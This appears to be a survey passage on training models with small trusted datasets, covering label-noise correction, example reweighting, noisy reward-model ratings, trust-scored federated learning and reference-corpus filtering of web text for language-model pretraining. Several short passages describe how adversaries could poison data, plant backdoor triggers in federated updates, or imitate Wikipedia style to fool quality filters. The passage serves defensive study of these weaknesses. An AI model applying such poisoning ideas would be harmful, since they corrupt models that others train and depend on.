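Black and Ye leave open whether verification queries help to estimate a mean in many dimensions. If the data have a standard deviation of about 1 in every direction, checking random points and averaging the real ones takes on the order of d/(αε²) queries. Estimating a coin's bias is a special case, so in general at least 1/(αε²) queries are necessary. The two bounds differ by a factor of d. Lower bounds for trusted sets given in advance don't settle the question, because queries beat such a bound in uniformity testing.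 The method used there relies on repeated values, which almost never occur in real-valued data. It therefore doesn't carry over directly, and a learner would need another way to tell which points are worth checking.

The same question is open for learning classifiers when each item has only one label. Zeng and Shen point out that without a trusted source, the best possible guarantee for such data is an error rate of about 1 − α, which is worse than guessing when 80 per cent of the workers are adversarial.

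More is known when the untrusted labels come from a single cheap labeller who is only sometimes wrong. The learner in *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) tries to predict where the cheap labeller will differ from an expert. This works only if some available rule predicts the differences perfectly. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes that requirement and uses the fewest possible queries for any cheap labeller, without knowing the labeller's accuracy in advance.

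## How do neural networks learn from a large untrusted set and a small trusted one?

Most of the guarantees so far don't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex. For networks, researchers have developed other methods that use a small trusted set to correct or down-weight the untrusted data during training. Researchers can use these methods without knowing the reliable fraction α, but they have to make assumptions about how bad data differ from good data. An adversary who violates those assumptions can defeat these methods.

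### Estimating how labels go wrong

Suppose that a program has labelled a million images from the text around them on web pages, and experts have labelled a few thousand more. The images are genuine, but many of the program's labels are wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, introduced gold loss correction for such data. The method estimates a corruption matrix C, where C_ij is the probability that an example of class i carries the label j in the untrusted data. It has three steps:

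1. It trains a network on the untrusted labels. For an input x, this network estimates the probability p̂(j | x) of each untrusted label j.
2. It averages these estimates over the k_i trusted examples of class i, which gives Ĉ_ij = (1/k_i) Σ p̂(j | x).
3. It trains a second network g. On trusted examples it uses the ordinary loss. On an untrusted example with label j, it uses −log Σ_i g_i(x)Ĉ_ij, where g_i(x) is the probability that g gives to class i.

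For example, suppose the program labels 70 per cent of cats as dogs and 10 per cent of dogs as cats, and the second network gives a picture a 90 per cent chance of being a cat. The chance that the picture's untrusted label is "dog" is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the label is "dog", the loss is −ln 0.72 = 0.33, compared with −ln 0.1 = 2.3 without the correction. Among many similar pictures of cats, 70 per cent carry the label "dog", and the network's prediction matches that share only if it gives "cat" a probability of 1.

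Estimating the matrix takes few trusted examples. If the corruption depends only on the class, the ideal first network gives the same output for every cat, so one trusted example of a cat would be enough to estimate the whole row for cats. Real networks are less consistent, but in one test on 100 classes, using the true matrix instead of the estimate lowered the average error by only about one percentage point.

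The table shows results with 5 per cent of the data trusted. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and IMDB contains positive and negative film reviews. Each figure is the error rate averaged over corruption strengths from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Dataset | Trusted examples | Wrong labels | Trusted data alone | All data, no correction | Gold loss correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
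| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Random class | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | One fixed other class | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | Random class | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | Random similar class | 82.4% | 50.9% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | One fixed other class | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |
| IMDB | 1,250 | Random class | 36.9% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
| IMDB | 1,250 | The opposite class | 36.9% | 49.2% | 25.2% |

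The method can work even when almost every label is wrong, because a label that is always wrong in the same way still identifies the class. It needs the rows of C to differ enough to tell the classes apart, rather than a minimum α. If every label is random, all the rows are the same and the untrusted labels are useless.

The correction adds less when the network can already learn well from the noisy labels. Hendrycks and colleagues also labelled CIFAR-10 with a weak classifier that was right only 40 per cent of the time. Training with a correction based on 500 trusted images gave an error of 26.9 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent from the trusted images alone. But training on the weak labels without correction already gave 28.3 per cent.

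The method also assumes that, once the input is known, the untrusted label carries no further information about the true class. This holds whenever the input determines the class. But a single matrix describes each class only on average, and an adversary can exploit that. If the adversary labels every cat of one rare breed as a dog, and the breed makes up 2 per cent of cats, the matrix shows a 2 per cent error rate for cats in general. The corrected network will still learn to classify this breed as dogs.

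### Weighting examples by their gradients

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, don't model the corruption at all. At each training step, their method asks which untrusted examples would also reduce the loss on the trusted set. Let θ be the network's parameters, f_i the loss on untrusted example i, and F the average loss on the trusted set. A small step that gives example i a weight w_i changes θ by −s·w_i∇f_i(θ), where s is the step size. To a first approximation, this lowers F by s·w_i⟨∇f_i(θ), ∇F(θ)⟩. The method therefore sets

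w_i ∝ max(0, ⟨∇f_i(θ), ∇F(θ)⟩)

and scales the weights in each batch to sum to 1.

For example, suppose a network with two parameters has a trusted gradient of (2, 1), and three untrusted examples have gradients (3, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, 1). Their inner products with the trusted gradient are 6, 2 and −3, so their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The weighted gradient is (2.25, 0.5), and a small descent step using it lowers the trusted loss three times as much as a step with equal weights. Computing the weights makes training take about three times as long.

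Ren and colleagues tested the method with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted. In one setting the wrong labels were random, and in the other they were all a single "background" class, as happens when annotators overlook an object. The table gives error rates.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-10, background | CIFAR-100, background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trusted images | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
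| Trusted images alone | 53.4% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 91.9% |
| Untrusted images, equal weights | 32.0% | 49.3% | 40.5% | 62.2% |
| Untrusted images, random weights | 13.9% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 63.4% |
| Equal weights, then fine-tuning on trusted images | 21.3% | 45.5% | 17.2% | 45.8% |
| Gradient-based weights | 13.1% | 38.7% | 13.3% | 40.7% |

Gradient-based weights do far better than training on the trusted images alone, but training a network from scratch on only those images is a weak baseline, and other comparisons are closer. When the wrong labels were random, weights drawn at random did almost as well on CIFAR-10, perhaps because they keep the network from memorising individual labels. In the background setting, stopping ordinary training early and then fine-tuning on the 100 trusted images gave an error of 14.8 per cent, against 13.3 per cent for the gradient-based weights.

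The method's benefit was clearest when the trusted set was very small. On CIFAR-10 with a background class, reducing the trusted set to 15 images lowered the method's performance by only about two percentage points, and using more than 100 images brought no further improvement. Fine-tuning needed about 1,000 trusted images to match it.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two approaches and found gold loss correction much better. With 2,500 trusted CIFAR-10 images and random wrong labels, its average error was 9.0 per cent, against 30.5 per cent for gradient-based weights. The test conditions favoured gold loss correction, because the corruption depended only on the class. The weighting method may also have been poorly tuned, since its error rose to 33.3 per cent with five times as many trusted images.

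The weighting method assumes that whatever lowers the trusted loss also helps on new data from p*, instead of assuming a known α. Ren and colleagues prove that the trusted loss never rises if the steps are small enough. But training on the trusted set alone can also keep that loss from rising, and the proof doesn't bound the error on new examples. An adversary can try to make examples whose gradients agree with the trusted gradient but that also teach the network to behave harmfully on inputs unlike the trusted ones.

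Later methods learn a rule for setting the weights. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes Meta-Weight-Net, a 2019 method that learns a smooth function from an example's loss to its weight by adjusting the function to lower the loss on the trusted set. *Distilling Effective Supervision from Severe Label Noise* (2019) presents IEG, which uses the trusted set to estimate new labels as well as weights. Correcting a label can preserve information that a weight of zero throws away, but *Efficient Bilevel Optimization for Meta Label Correction in Noisy Label Learning* (2026) notes that weighting methods usually take less computation.

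### Fine-tuning language models on noisy feedback

Developers often fine-tune a language model on example answers, then on people's judgements of its answers, and both kinds of data contain mistakes. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) raises or lowers the weight of each example in the first stage according to whether training on it improves performance on a small trusted set. Mixing the trusted examples into the rest instead gives harmful examples the same weight as good ones, which can erode abilities the model already has. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites gains of 0.8 to 2.0 points from reweighting the loss when a model learns to find names in text from data with 15 to 40 per cent of the labels wrong.

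*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses judgements of answers to train a reward model, which scores a language model's answers to guide its further training. It combines loss correction with error rates that vary from one answer to the next. A single corruption matrix describes people's errors poorly because they may agree that an answer ignored the instructions but disagree about whether advice should be practical or comforting.

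Let μ be the probability that a good answer receives a bad rating, and ν the probability that a bad answer receives a good one. Let ℓ₁ be the reward model's loss if the answer is good and ℓ₀ its loss if the answer is bad. The method replaces the loss on a good rating with

((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀)/(1 − μ − ν),

and the loss on a bad rating with

((1 − μ)ℓ₀ − νℓ₁)/(1 − μ − ν).

Suppose the answer is good, with μ = 0.2, ν = 0.1, ℓ₁ = 0.5 and ℓ₀ = 1. The corrected loss is 0.36 for a good rating and 1.07 for a bad one. A good answer is rated good 80 per cent of the time and bad 20 per cent of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.5, exactly the loss with a correct rating.

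A second network predicts μ and ν for every answer, and the method uses these predictions to correct the noisy ratings. It trains this network so that the answers and their corrected ratings, taken together, resemble the trusted answers and ratings as closely as possible.

Pan and colleagues kept 5 per cent of three datasets clean and corrupted the rest artificially, making errors more likely on some answers than on others. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average. SelectiveRM is the strongest competing method that uses no clean ratings, and TrainRef is the strongest that does use them.

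| Method | Uses clean ratings | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Gold loss correction | Yes | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| Meta-Weight-Net | Yes | 0.062 | 0.423 | 0.716 |
| IEG | Yes | 0.123 | 0.434 | 0.728 |
| SelectiveRM | No | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef | Yes | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | Yes | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

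SelectiveRM used no clean ratings but beat the older methods that did, and it nearly matched TrainRef. How a method models the errors seems to matter more than whether it uses clean ratings. When Pan and colleagues replaced the separate error rates in CleanRM with a single rate for all answers, its R² on HelpSteer fell from 0.343 to 0.100. They didn't report results for a reward model trained on the clean ratings alone, so the results don't show how much the noisy ratings contributed.

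Better reward models also led to safer language models. Pan and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-8B with several of the reward models and tested it on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. It responded safely to 66.5 per cent of them after training with the uncorrected reward model, 74.9 per cent with TrainRef and 79.4 per cent with CleanRM.

Instead of a known α, this method assumes that μ + ν is below 1 for every answer. As the sum approaches 1, the ratings carry less information and the correction magnifies their noise. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) similarly assumes that fewer than half of people's stated preferences are reversed. Without trusted data, a learner needs an assumption of this kind, just as it needed most of the data to be reliable to give a single estimate of a mean.

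The artificial errors in these experiments weren't designed to defeat CleanRM. An adversary could concentrate false ratings on kinds of answers that the clean ratings barely cover, where the method has little basis for estimating μ and ν.

### Scoring updates in distributed training

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each device (or client) trains it on its own data, and the server averages the changes they send back. A single malicious client can ruin a plain average by sending a huge change. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small trusted set of its own, called the root dataset. The server computes its own update g₀ from this set and gives client i's update g_i the trust score

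T_i = max(0, ⟨g_i, g₀⟩/(‖g_i‖·‖g₀‖)).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two updates. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by the trust scores:

g = Σ T_i (‖g₀‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ T_i.

This resembles weighting whole sources by their discrepancy from a trusted sample, but the server recalculates the weights in every round.

Suppose g₀ = (1, 0) and three clients send (0.8, 0.6), (6, 8) and (−50, 0). Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. After rescaling, the second update becomes (0.6, 0.8), and the weighted average is about (0.71, 0.69). A plain average would be (−14.4, 2.9), which points almost the opposite way from g₀.

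Cao and colleagues used a root dataset of 100 examples and made 20 per cent of the clients malicious. The table shows the highest error rate under any of five attacks, including one designed to target FLTrust. The median rule takes the median of the clients' values for each parameter.

| Data | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, worst attack | Median, worst attack | FLTrust, worst attack |
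|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, unevenly distributed | 4% | 28% | 90% | 6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 10% | 90% | 27% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16% | 90% | 82% | 20% |
| Phone sensor readings | 3% | 32% | 13% | 5% |
| Images of tissue samples | 10% | 64% | 47% | 14% |

On the digits, training on the root dataset alone gave an error of 21 per cent, so the clients' data were useful even though some clients were malicious. Both parts of the rule were necessary. Counting updates with negative cosines raised the error on the digits to at least 90 per cent under every attack, and leaving out the rescaling raised it to 94 per cent under an attack that sends greatly enlarged updates.

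The root dataset removes the need for an honest majority. Under an attack designed to defeat it, FLTrust was nearly as accurate as plain averaging without an attack when roughly 40 to 60 per cent of clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client. It doesn't require knowing how many clients are malicious, and it did significantly better than the plain average, the median and other standard aggregation rules on three image datasets.

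FLTrust instead assumes that the root dataset is clean and resembles the clients' data. *FoggyTrust* (2026) warns that the trust scores become unreliable when it doesn't. A clean root dataset can be easy to get if the server's owner has already trained the model on trusted data. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), for example, keeps 1,000 images from an earlier training stage to protect later fine-tuning.

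Cao and colleagues also prove that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, however many clients are malicious. The proof requires a strongly convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The bound shrinks only as √(d/k), where d is the number of parameters and k is the size of the root dataset. Learning from the root dataset alone gives the same rate, so only the experiments show that the clients' data help. The network for the digits has more than 100,000 parameters, so √(d/k) is greater than 30 for a root dataset of 100 examples.

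An adversary can still send updates that partly agree with the root update. An update at an angle of 60 degrees to g₀ gets a trust score of 0.5, but its component perpendicular to g₀ is 87 per cent as long as the whole update, and the adversary can choose that component's direction. The server can't just require a smaller angle, because a root dataset of 100 examples gives a noisy direction, and honest updates may also differ from it considerably.

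Backdoors change a model's behaviour only on inputs that contain a hidden trigger. They are harder to detect because the root dataset contains no examples of the trigger. The backdoor attack that Cao and colleagues tried succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. But *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) lists backdoors as a known weakness of defences based on cosine similarity, and describes meaningful guarantees under less restrictive assumptions as an unsolved problem.

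## How do curated reference corpora filter web-scale text?

Comparing every example with a trusted set during training takes a great deal of compute at the scale of text language models need. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) provides a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually filter such a pool once, before training. They score each page against a reference corpus, such as Wikipedia, textbooks or a set of good answers to questions, and keep the pages that score best.

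The crawl is the untrusted data, and the reference corpus takes the place of the trusted set. But the reference is rarely a sample from a defined target distribution. Developers mostly care how well the trained model does on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and they choose the reference accordingly.

### Training a classifier

Most recent filters use a classifier. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure:

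1. Take equal numbers of documents from the reference corpus and the crawl.
2. Convert each document into a list of numbers that represents its content (384 numbers in their experiments).
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
4. Score every page in the crawl by the probability that it is a reference document, and keep the top-scoring share.

For a page x, an ideal classifier gives the score

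s(x) = p_ref(x)/(p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the page's probabilities under the reference and the crawl. A page that is nine times as probable under the reference scores 0.9.

The DCLM-Baseline filter in *DataComp-LM* uses fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and pairs of words. Its reference corpus combines popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5) with OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. Nait Saada and colleagues list versions of these with 325,000 and 240,000 documents. The filter keeps the top 10 per cent of the pages left after an earlier cleaning by simple rules. About 3.8 trillion tokens remain, or between 1 and 2 per cent of the original pool.

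Other developers have a language model rate a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict the ratings. For FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the usual cut-off is 3. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a set of English and French models, describes a classifier trained on 500,000 rated pages. The developers used it to keep the top 10 per cent of their corpus, or 651 billion tokens. These filters use the language model's ratings as their standard, and those ratings may differ from a human expert's.

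*MiniCPM4* (2025) describes a reference set that mixes highly rated pages, ELI5, OpenHermes, educational materials, model-written textbooks and selected web pages. Its developers reasoned that text which improves a language model should also make a good reference. *Ultra-FineWeb* (2025) presents a similarly built dataset of about 1 trillion English and 120 billion Chinese tokens. In small training runs, models trained on it outperformed those trained on FineWeb-Edu and its Chinese counterpart.

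The approach goes back at least to GPT-3, whose filter used WebText, Wikipedia and online books as the reference, according to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023). To preserve some variety, the filter kept a page with score s whenever s > 1 − β, where β was drawn at random from a Pareto distribution with shape 9. If the distribution starts at zero, a page scoring 0.9 had a 42 per cent chance of being kept, and a page scoring 0.5 had about a 3 per cent chance.

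### Why the selected text may not resemble the reference

A strict classifier filter can select text that is less like the reference than the unfiltered web is. Suppose there are only three types of page:

| Type of page | Share of the reference | Share of the web | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked answers | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Encyclopedic articles | 60% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Everything else | 30% | 80% | 0.4 |

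The total variation distance between the reference and the whole web is 0.5. If the filter keeps the top 20 per cent of the web, the worked answers and the articles remain, and the distance between the reference and the kept pages falls to 0.35. At the top 1 per cent, only worked answers remain and the distance rises to 0.9. The classifier ranks pages by the ratio p_ref/p_web, so the strictest filter keeps the pages most overrepresented in the reference relative to the web, even if they are only a small part of the reference.

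Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained 350-million-parameter models on text from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, using several references and degrees of filtering. For most references, stricter filtering improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But as filtering became stricter, the models' loss on the reference documents first fell and then rose. With two of the references, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

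The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't come from imitating the whole reference. Nait Saada and colleagues argue that the parts of a reference that look like ordinary web text are often its worst parts, so a strict filter in effect cleans the reference too. In one experiment, they used the top 20 per cent of the crawl as a much larger reference. A model trained directly on this reference reached 50.1 per cent accuracy, while one trained on the 1 per cent of the crawl that scored best against this reference reached 53.8 per cent.

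### Perplexity and importance resampling

An older method uses only p_ref. It trains a simple language model on clean text and computes each page's perplexity,

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_ref(x_t | preceding words)),

where T is the number of words. A page whose words each have a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50. Pages with a high perplexity are unlike the clean text, and the filter discards them. *CCNet* (2019) made this method a common part of web-text pipelines.

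A perplexity filter can reject useful pages that are merely unusual. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested hand-written rules together with a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia and books, and found that the combination removed 18 per cent of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. Exempting highly rated pages raised the trained model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, from 54.1 to 57.5 per cent.

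Importance resampling uses the ratio p_ref/p_web, as a classifier does, but treats it as a sampling weight instead of applying a cut-off. In the example with three types of page, it would aim for the reference's own proportions of 10, 60 and 30 per cent. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, introduced a method called DSIR that estimates the ratio from word counts. It assigns every word and pair of neighbouring words to one of 10,000 buckets. If bucket j accounts for a share a_j of the reference and b_j of the pool, and a document has z_j entries in it, the document's weight is

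w(x) = Π_j (a_j/b_j)^(z_j).

DSIR then draws documents without replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights.

To see how this works, suppose the only words are "research", "the" and "click". Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the reference and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 in the pool, so the ratios are 2, 1 and 0.25. The pool contains three documents:

| Document | "research" | "the" | "click" | Weight | Chance of being drawn first |
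|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2³ = 8 | 87.7% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2² × 0.25 = 1 | 11.0% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 | 1.4% |

The weights also depend on length. A ten-word document in the pool's typical proportions (3, 3 and 4) has a weight of 1/32, while a twenty-word document in the same proportions has 1/1,024. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that DSIR therefore favours short documents, and tests a version that averages the logarithms of the ratios instead of adding them.

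Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the reference to select about 3 per cent of the Pile, a collection of 1.6 billion short passages. Small models trained on this selection averaged 82.3 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, compared with 80.3 for random selection. A GPT-3-style filter gave 79.9, slightly below random selection, perhaps because part of the Pile had already been through a similar filter.

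Nait Saada and colleagues later compared a classifier with another resampling method, CRISP. CRISP gave a lower loss on the reference, but it gave better accuracy only when the reference consisted of questions from the test itself. The classifier did better when the reference was a general collection of instructions and answers.

### Ranking pages by similarity to a few examples

If developers judge a model by benchmarks, they can use benchmark questions as the reference. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, do this with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR:

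1. It represents about 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web pages as lists of numbers.
2. For each question, it ranks the sampled pages by similarity.
3. It scores each page by the best rank it received from any question.
4. It trains a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10 per cent of the sample, and uses it to score the whole pool.

A page that ranks third for one question and near the bottom for all the others beats a page that ranks 500th for every question. Ranking pages this way gave an average benchmark accuracy of 62.2 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for ranking by average similarity. The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, and using the test questions instead made almost no difference.

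The intermediate ranking also matters. A classifier trained directly to separate benchmark questions from web pages was right 99.5 per cent of the time, but training on the text it selected gave an accuracy of only 59.7 per cent. Questions and web pages look so different that a classifier can separate them without learning which pages would help answer the questions.

### Learning the value of data from its effect

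The methods above assume that text resembling the reference is good to train on. *DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how training on a document affects the model. The method is related to the gradient-based weights of Ren and colleagues, but it trains a separate network, the DataRater, to predict a document's value from its text. The DataRater scores the documents in a batch, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. A language model then takes two training steps with those weights. The method computes how changing the weights would affect the model's loss on held-out text, and adjusts the DataRater to reduce that loss. Once trained, the DataRater can score new documents, and the developer discards the lowest-scoring ones.

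The best share of text to discard depended on how clean the corpus already was: 10 per cent for C4, a well-filtered web corpus, 50 per cent for a less filtered version of it, and 75 per cent for the Pile. Filtering saved up to 46.6 per cent of the computation needed to match a billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, but brought little benefit on C4. Training the DataRater takes about 58 per cent as much computation as training one such model, so it saves computation overall only if developers reuse it or train larger models.

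The held-out text in these experiments came from the same corpus as the training text, so the DataRater learned which documents help a model learn that corpus faster, not which ones are trustworthy. The method would also work with a curated held-out set, but Calian and colleagues didn't test this on real text.

### How much the filters improve models

Mizrahi and colleagues ran a well-controlled comparison of filters. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each filter started from the same cleaned web pool and kept 10 per cent of the tokens.

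| Filter | Reference | Average accuracy on ten benchmarks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| DCLM-Baseline | ELI5 and OpenHermes | 64.8% | 63.1% |
| BETR | 39 other benchmarks | 65.0% | 63.1% |
| BETR | The same ten benchmarks | 66.5% | 62.6% |

The average gains are modest, but filtering saves a lot of computation. In smaller training runs, BETR aimed at the ten benchmarks reached the same average accuracy as training on unfiltered text with about a fifth of the computation. The saving was greatest for factual questions. On another pool, it was about tenfold for ARC-Easy but less than twofold for Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

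*Nemotron-CC* reports a larger gain. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, 73 per cent of which came from the dataset being tested. The model trained with their best subset scored 59.0 per cent on MMLU, compared with 53.4 per cent for the model trained with DCLM's dataset. But a language model had generated nearly half of that subset from web pages, so filtering explains only part of the gain.

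In a separate test of the filter alone, Su and colleagues combined three classifiers by giving each page the highest of its three ranks. The combination rated 25 per cent of the text as high quality, compared with 8 per cent for the FineWeb-Edu classifier and 11 per cent for DCLM's. Average accuracy was 59.4 per cent with the combination, 59.0 with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 58.4 with DCLM's. The main benefit was two to three times as much text of about the same quality.

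### The choice of reference matters more than its size

A very small reference can work well. Nait Saada and colleagues used references ranging from 2,250 documents to 6.3 million. The smallest, made of ARC-Easy questions, gave the best accuracy on ARC-Easy. The largest, a collection of mathematical web pages, reduced accuracy when the filter was very strict, probably because the selected text was too specialised. The references differed in content as well as size, so the experiment doesn't show how much enlarging a given reference would help.

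Mizrahi and colleagues changed the reference while keeping the rest of BETR the same. They trained each model on about 140 billion tokens and tested it on the ten benchmarks:

| Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 56.0% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 52.3% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 52.6% |
| Wikipedia | 55.9% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 56.3% |
| ELI5 and OpenHermes | 60.2% |
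| School-style mathematics problems | 60.4% |
| All of the above | 59.6% |
| 39 other benchmarks | 60.9% |

Using Wikipedia, the traditional standard of quality, as the reference brought no improvement with this method, and using scientific papers made the models worse. Accurate, well-written text is therefore not always the best reference for choosing training data. The references that worked best consist mostly of questions and answers, as the benchmarks do.

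A more varied reference also helps. When Mizrahi and colleagues added the 39 benchmarks to the reference one at a time, accuracy on the ten separate benchmarks hardly changed over the first five additions and then rose steadily. A narrow reference can make a model worse at tasks the usual benchmarks don't cover. The model trained on text selected for the ten benchmarks scored highest on them, but only 44.2 per cent on the other 39, compared with 46.3 per cent for DCLM-Baseline.

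In a different setting, Xie and colleagues continued training an existing model on text selected for one of eight specialised tasks, and measured how a mismatch between the text and the task affected the score. The worst-matched selection for a task lowered the score by 6 per cent on average, and by 30 per cent in the worst case.

### How strictly to filter

The best share to keep grows with the size of the training run. Mizrahi and colleagues compared four levels of filtering and fitted the rule

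F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25,

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The rule gives 4 per cent at 10^20 operations and 22 per cent at 10^23. Small models do best on a narrow selection, while larger ones can also learn from noisier and more varied text. The shift is slower when a model of fixed size trains on more and more text.

If the rule held indefinitely, filtering would stop being useful at about 4 × 10^25 operations. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate of about 5 × 10^26 for the largest existing runs, which is already beyond that point. But Mizrahi and colleagues caution that the rule may not hold at such scales. Their pool had also been cleaned and deduplicated, so keeping all of it is not the same as training on the raw web.

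The rule also assumes there is always enough text. Keeping the top 10 per cent of Mizrahi and colleagues' pool leaves 630 billion tokens, so training a model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 24 passes through them. DCLM's dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, but about three quarters are near-duplicates, which leaves only about 1 trillion distinct tokens.

### Repeating good text or admitting more

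*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that each pass over the same text adds less than the one before, and that the total benefit has a limit. This makes planning harder, because developers use scaling laws fitted to small runs to predict the results of large ones. According to *InfoLaw* (2026), the usual laws work well for fresh text but become unreliable when filtered text is repeated.

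*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes over DCLM's filtered text with one pass over the ten-times-larger pool it came from. The filtered text gave better models across a wide range of training budgets, but only with adjusted weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. The table shows how a model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of filtered text, scored on a scaled average of 22 tasks.

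| Passes over the filtered text | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 |

Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the loss from ten passes over the data. Fang and colleagues suggest raising it roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. Repetition does the most harm when the model is large relative to the amount of text. When there were too few distinct tokens, training on the larger pool was better.

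Mohri and colleagues go further by letting models repeat the unfiltered text as well. They trained models of different sizes on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl for as long as the models kept improving, and measured the loss on three collections of cleaner English text. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, including those that removed only repetitive pages or pages not in English.

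The small sample puts strict filters at a disadvantage. DCLM's filter kept 2.1 per cent of it, or about 14 million tokens, so a training run of 10 billion tokens would repeat them about 700 times. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and a milder filter that keeps 13 per cent. The unfiltered text still did better if the model was large enough, but this took much more computation with larger samples. Extrapolating to the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that the unfiltered web would overtake the mildly filtered version at about 10^30 operations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest existing runs use. Such a long extrapolation could be far off, but it suggests that filtering will remain useful for some time.

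Adding pages with their words in random order improved large models after enough training, perhaps because the pages still showed which words occur together. Adding random strings of letters did large models little harm. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network can process bad text separately from good text, while a small one uses the same parameters for both. They expect false statements that look like good text to be more harmful, since a model trained on many pages saying that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. In a small search of Common Crawl, they found at least ten times as many pages that supported the correct answers to test questions as pages that contradicted them.

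### What filtering removes

A filter based on a reference corpus tends to remove good text that differs from the corpus in topic or style. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites a finding that classifiers can remove good text in dialects and colloquial language. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a classifier trained with DCLM's reference corpus tended to give news articles low scores, probably because they don't look like answers to questions.

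In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) scored pages on 26 subjects with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Science pages scored among the highest, and filtering at the usual cut-offs would leave some subjects heavily over-represented. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the average score for every subject, so the classifier was partly measuring style, which a poisoner could imitate.

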